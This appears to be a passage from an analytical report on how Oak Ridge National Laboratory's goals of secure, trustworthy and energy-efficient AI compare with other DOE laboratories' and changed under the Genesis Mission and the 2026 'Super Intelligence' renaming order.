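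ORNL often supports its claims about efficient hardware with Frontier's place on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by calculations per watt on a standard mathematical test. Its documents give three different ranks. *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022), an announcement by ORNL's supercomputing centre, OLCF, gives the highest, No. 1, with 62.68 billion calculations a second per watt. TOP500 lists that figure for Frontier TDS, a small test system of the same design. Balaprakash's late-2024 deck gives No. 2, which was probably the full machine's rank in 2022, since TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) listed it at No. 11 in June 2024. The magazine feature gives No. 22.

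On the June 2026 list, Frontier was 40th, with 54.98 billion calculations a second per watt. Its efficiency had risen slightly from 52.59 in June 2024, but newer machines had overtaken it. The rank also understates how efficient Frontier is for its size. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) notes that smaller systems have an advantage over larger ones with the same technology, and the test system was still 20th. Of the five machines that exceed a quintillion calculations a second on the test (TOP500, 2026), Frontier is the third most efficient, behind JUPITER in Germany and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore.

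Lux, a new ORNL supercomputer that DOE and the chip company AMD are jointly funding, was not on the June list. It entered the TOP500 speed ranking in November 2026 at No. 14. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's description of Lux does not include a Green500 rank or its power consumption. A Green500 rank would be of little use for judging AI energy efficiency, because the test uses 64-bit numbers and AI training can use much shorter ones. Each Lux processor is about 64 times faster at 8-bit training than at 64-bit calculation.

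Gleason hoped that other kinds of hardware would eventually need far less energy than graphics processors. He mentioned neuromorphic chips, and also quantum computers if engineers can build them large enough and correct their errors. In a typical neuromorphic chip, artificial neurons send pulses only when their inputs are strong enough, so inactive parts need little power. The chip loses much of this advantage on tasks that keep all its neurons busy.

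In July 2026 DOE chose ORNL to lead a project on low-energy AI under the Genesis Mission, the department's national AI-for-science programme. ORNL researcher Prasanna Date (not Prasanna Balaprakash, who directs the Initiative) leads the project. According to ORNL, Date's team will use neuromorphic computing to analyse scientific data faster and at lower cost than conventional AI, with equivalent accuracy. These are aims, and the new project has no results yet. Holding accuracy equal is a good test because it would let the team compare energy per result, which the Frontier papers did not do.

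### The data centre and the grid

In early 2026 ORNL extended its energy work from models and chips to the buildings that house them. ORNL's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory launches the Next-Generation Data Centers Institute* describes an internal institute with six research areas:

- cooling, from the chip to the whole system;
- power equipment that loses less electricity between the source and the server;
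- connection to the grid;
- scheduling of computing work and energy use;
- physical and digital security;
- models of how AI infrastructure will affect energy, jobs and materials.

ORNL says, without giving a source, that cooling can account for 40 to 60 percent of a data centre's energy. If a centre used half its energy on cooling, eliminating that half would save as much as doubling the efficiency of every model and chip inside it. Better cooling would save much less at a centre that already cools efficiently.

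Work on the grid aims to help utilities meet demand. A data centre that postpones jobs when demand is high can help a utility avoid shortages and put off building new lines, but it may use just as much electricity over the year. ORNL's announcement cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centres' share of US electricity could rise from more than 4 percent to as much as 17 percent by 2030. With growth on that scale, total consumption can rise even if efficient models use less energy for each task. ORNL's MEGA-DC project forecasts the costs and benefits of the grid upgrades that this growth would require.

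Such forecasts need data that companies rarely publish. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told a House hearing in February 2026 that very few data-centre operators disclose their energy and water use. Analysts have to make assumptions instead, he said, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*.

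## How ORNL's aims differ from other laboratories' and how they changed after 2023

In May 2025, Balaprakash credited "the integration of domain expertise with advanced scalable AI methodologies" with setting ORNL's AI research apart, according to the laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*. He did not mention the three aims in this explanation. He was discussing foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that scientists then adapt to particular tasks. Six ORNL projects had just won computing time to train them, including one on satellite images, one on turbulence and one on building 3D images from incomplete scans.

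Other DOE laboratories could describe themselves the same way. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a project at Lawrence Berkeley to use AI to design and run particle accelerators, and one at Fermilab to design microchips for space and other extreme environments. Both projects combine specialist knowledge with AI methods. Fewer laboratories have computing power like ORNL's, but Argonne and Livermore also have exascale machines.

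Combining science with national security doesn't distinguish ORNL either. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) names science, energy and national security as the core missions of the whole department. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Researchers Showcase AI Leadership at AI+ Expo* (2026) ties the laboratory's AI work to "scientific discovery and national competitiveness". If ORNL's programme is distinctive, it is more likely because of its three aims.

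### Who else pursues the three aims

Livermore's AI Assurance Testbed is the closest counterpart to CAISER's work on AI model security. According to the Department of Energy, the testbed checks models for vulnerabilities, resistance to attack and suitability for critical energy uses. The department's cybersecurity and emergency office leads the work, which is meant to help engineers design secure AI for the power grid.

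Other parts of DOE also study threats from AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. It has a team that tests whether a model could help a country or a non-state group develop a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Los Alamos also agreed with OpenAI to study how AI models affect people's ability to carry out biological laboratory work. ORNL's CAISER has a broader remit than any of these efforts because it also covers deepfakes and face recognition.

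Trustworthiness is an even older concern at the weapons laboratories. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories have since relied heavily on simulation to judge whether weapons would work. This gave them a strong reason to develop verification and validation methods long before ORNL grouped those methods under AI. NNSA now funds mathematical research on verifying and validating AI results. It also supported Sandia-led work on the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a scheme for judging how reliable an AI system is when mistakes would have serious consequences.

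Many other laboratories also aim for energy efficiency. DOE's Office of Science, which oversees Argonne, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest as well as ORNL, invests in energy-efficient algorithms and in models built into the hardware of experimental facilities. Argonne lets researchers test several kinds of specialised AI processor. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a neuromorphic system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, to Sandia. ORNL often cites how many calculations Frontier performs per watt, but Livermore's El Capitan performs more.

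ORNL differs mainly in how it organises this research. Within the Department of Energy, the cybersecurity office leads the Livermore testbed, NNSA funds much of the work on trust, and the Office of Science funds efficient algorithms. ORNL's AI Initiative puts all three aims under one director and one internal budget. Other laboratories among the 17 may have a similar arrangement, and a laboratory can do the same research without grouping it in one programme. Livermore, for example, could claim all three aims based on its testbed, its part in NNSA's work on trust, and El Capitan.

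By 2026 ORNL's leaders had less reason to stress how its aims differed from other laboratories'. Gina Tourassi spoke of a "One DOE" mindset, in which researchers across the department share infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called for standards and tests, programmes to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and work to reduce the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ORNL was already aiming for secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, and it presented the order as a good match for that aim.

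ORNL's response also had an ethical side. According to ORNL, Balaprakash said the Initiative would create technologies that "support ethical and societal goals" and that Frontier's energy-efficient computing allowed the laboratory to train large models "in a responsible way". ORNL described sustainable development as a guiding principle throughout its 40 years of AI research. The Initiative's plans from before 2023 do not support this claim, since they did not yet list saving energy among the reasons for the research.

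DOE used similar language in 2024, when it proposed a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its four parts were data prepared for AI, large computers, applications, and "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models and systems. ORNL's first two aims, security and trustworthiness, were then close to the wording of both the White House and DOE, while its third, energy efficiency, set it apart.

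President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the previous administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". But the order's vocabulary remained in use at DOE and its laboratories. ORNL's announcement of May 2025 describes a turbulence model with "Trustworthy" in its full name and a plan to adapt other models for the "energy transition", a phrase usually associated with the move away from fossil fuels.

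DOE's AI strategy, dated October 2025, still commits the department to "ethical, responsible, and secure" use of AI. It lists experts in AI ethics among the staff DOE wants to hire and keep, and makes the spread of trustworthy AI a priority. The larger change is that increasing the electricity supply has become more prominent, though saving electricity remains a research topic. One group of AI uses is headed "AI for Energy Dominance", and the section on data centres covers flexible demand and "getting more energy online for all Americans".

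### The Genesis Mission and ORNL's shorter formula

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order directs DOE to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform where AI can help run experiments. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

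ORNL provides much of the Genesis Mission's infrastructure. It leads the American Science Cloud, which is meant to connect computers, instruments, data and networks across the 17 laboratories. It also hosts Lux, a machine with more than 500 nodes, each with several processors. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year are for Genesis (a node-hour is one hour on one node). A larger machine, Discovery, will arrive in 2028. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* lists autonomous science, in which AI systems and connected laboratories carry out experiments, as another of the mission's core systems.

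By the end of May 2026, ORNL had placed its AI aims under the Genesis programme. Its general AI page says the laboratory is helping to lead Genesis "by advancing secure, trustworthy, and efficient AI". The phrase no longer includes the word "energy", although the same page mentions "reducing energy demands" in the training of large models. ORNL still uses "energy-efficient" elsewhere. The AI Initiative's home page keeps the full phrase, and *ORNL researchers showcase AI-driven science at national expo*, an article about an event in May 2026, describes a "strategic focus on advancing energy-efficient AI".

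"Efficient" may be more accurate than "energy-efficient", because most of ORNL's published results are about speed, and a faster method is efficient in the broad sense even if nobody has measured its power use. But the shorter term makes it easier to count any gain in speed as success.

The meaning of "secure" has also broadened. On its AI page, ORNL promises systems designed with "built-in guardrails" against misuse and attack, which is close to CAISER's field. In the infrastructure ORNL builds for Genesis, security is more about controlling who may use a computer and what data they may put on it. Such controls would not stop a model from learning from poisoned examples. Lux, for instance, has controls that permit export-controlled data, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility plans to add stricter ones for protected health information and arms-related data.

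ORNL dropped explainability from its scheme in 2023, but it now says on its AI page that its researchers are developing "explainable methods" for subjects such as quantum materials and nuclear energy.

### What happened to ethics and climate

ORNL's 2026 AI page does not mention ethics, society or sustainability. Its language about guardrails and reliability covers some of the same concerns, but only those that involve attacks, misuse or scientific error. It does not obviously cover fairness or social benefit.

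ORNL probably lost little research because of this omission, since the parts of the 2023 message that disappeared most completely had the fewest projects.

Climate is different because ORNL does a great deal of research on it. A June overview (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) described the goal of making energy systems resilient to "abrupt and gradual changes in natural systems". The gradual changes could certainly include climate change, and the abrupt ones storms or floods, but the goal doesn't mention any of these.

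A Genesis project led by Benjamin Sulman is a clearer example of how ORNL now explains such research. It studies biogeochemical cycles, the movement of carbon, nitrogen and other elements through soil, water and living things. These cycles are a standard part of climate models because soils absorb and release greenhouse gases. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* instead says they matter because they affect "the availability of resources such as critical minerals".

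However, some neutral phrases are not substitutes for "climate". ORNL's ORBIT model already had "Earth system predictability" in its name in 2024, under the previous administration. Scientists use "Earth system" for the combined behaviour of air, oceans, land and ice, which is broader than climate.

### Why ORNL now writes "SI"

The most visible change of 2026, and the one least related to research, is in terminology. On 29 September, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

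The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The definition therefore covers a small program that predicts a fault in a neutron source, whereas AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities.

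ORNL's pages on Lux show "SI" replacing "AI". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*, from October 2025, called the machine the "Lux AI Cluster". In June 2026 the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility still offered partners help with "AI and HPC workloads" (HPC is high-performance computing). By the end of November the same sentence read "SI and HPC workloads" and the machine was the "Lux SI Cluster", though the page's technical specifications still gave its speed for "AI training".

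DOE has used the new term just as unevenly. Its October announcement of new Genesis awards uses "Super Intelligence", but Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in it had "AI" in their descriptions. The order binds only agencies, according to *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and a company, UT-Battelle, manages ORNL. The laboratory probably adopted the term because it works for DOE and publishes on the department's behalf. The new term is not evidence that ORNL has built a more capable kind of AI or changed its aims.

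### New priorities or new descriptions?

The AI Initiative, where the three aims began, continued after the change of administration. In May 2025 ORNL credited it and LDRD with funding the foundation-model projects, and called Balaprakash "director of AI programs". The Initiative still had its own group of projects in ORNL's LDRD report for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. In May 2026 the laboratory's AI page still described CAISER as an expansion of the Initiative. The programme was therefore probably running in 2026, but these sources do not confirm its budget or its director late in the year. Balaprakash's staff page names him as director but has no date.

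The Genesis awards are better evidence of what ORNL researchers now do for DOE. On 22 July 2026 the department chose the laboratory to lead nine projects and contribute to 32 more. ORNL describes the nine as follows.

| Field | Projects and leaders |
|---|---|
| Fusion | Power plant design (Katarzyna Borowiec); materials for reactors (Ying Yang) |
| Materials and minerals | Foundation models for manufacturing (Stephen DeWitt); discovery of rare earth elements (Xin Gu) |
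| Water, soil and Earth systems | Surface and groundwater forecasts (Dan Lu); soil processes (Benjamin Sulman); streamflow and river temperature (Dali Wang) |
| Computing | Low-energy AI (Prasanna Date); network traffic for automated research (Mariam Kiran) |

Of the nine projects, only Date's is about one of the three aims, and none is described as research on AI security or trustworthiness. Fusion, critical minerals and manufacturing are prominent, which fits the present administration's interest in energy supply and domestic industry. This could suggest that ORNL has moved from making AI secure and trustworthy to using it as quickly as possible.

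The comparison is limited because DOE selected these projects to meet national challenges it had set, whereas ORNL chooses its own LDRD projects. Applications also dominated the LDRD projects on AI that finished in fiscal year 2023, while security and trustworthiness were the main themes of those that finished in 2025. Because LDRD projects usually last two or three years, most of the later group would have started before Trump returned to office, so they are evidence of ORNL's priorities after 2023 but not of its response to the new administration.

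The people and research topics involved also suggest continuity. Dan Lu, who leads the water-forecasting project, earlier led the flood study that combined uncertainty quantification with explainability. A water manager deciding how much to release from a reservoir needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, so her new project may well include research on trustworthiness even though it is named for its application. The Initiative listed neuromorphic computing among its areas of expertise in 2018. CAISER announced Photon, its large-scale testing tool, in March 2026, four months after Genesis began.

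The stronger argument that ORNL's aims really changed concerns the kind of AI that Genesis promotes. Rafael Ferreira da Silva's team at ORNL is building AI agents that coordinate cameras, computing on Frontier and decisions about plant experiments. According to ORNL, the system cuts the cycle of detecting changes in plants from a week to less than a minute. Ferreira da Silva said that the field was moving from AI as an assistant to a stage where "agents actively run the science", with scientists supervising where it matters most. If an agent chooses the next experiment within a minute, a scientist has little time to notice that its last result was wrong, so trustworthiness matters more than it did for a model that only advised people.

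Genesis requires its teams to evaluate whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions. These evaluations are useful, but they do not measure trustworthiness. A system could double the number of materials a laboratory discovers and still give no warning when one of its predictions is unreliable.

The evidence suggests that ORNL continued its research after 2023 but changed its stated purpose. It still works on attacks, uncertainty and low-power computing, often with the same people. In 2023 it justified this work partly by responsibility and sustainability, whereas in 2026 it mainly cites faster discovery, national security and economic competition.

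Genesis funding could turn that change of purpose into a larger change in research. The 12 second-phase Genesis awards of October 2026 total $159 million, or about $13 million each, which is more than 40 times the yearly cost of an average LDRD project at ORNL. The comparison is inexact because the awards may run for several years and pay for teams at more than one institution, but Genesis could still easily outweigh the small fund from which the three aims came. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it.
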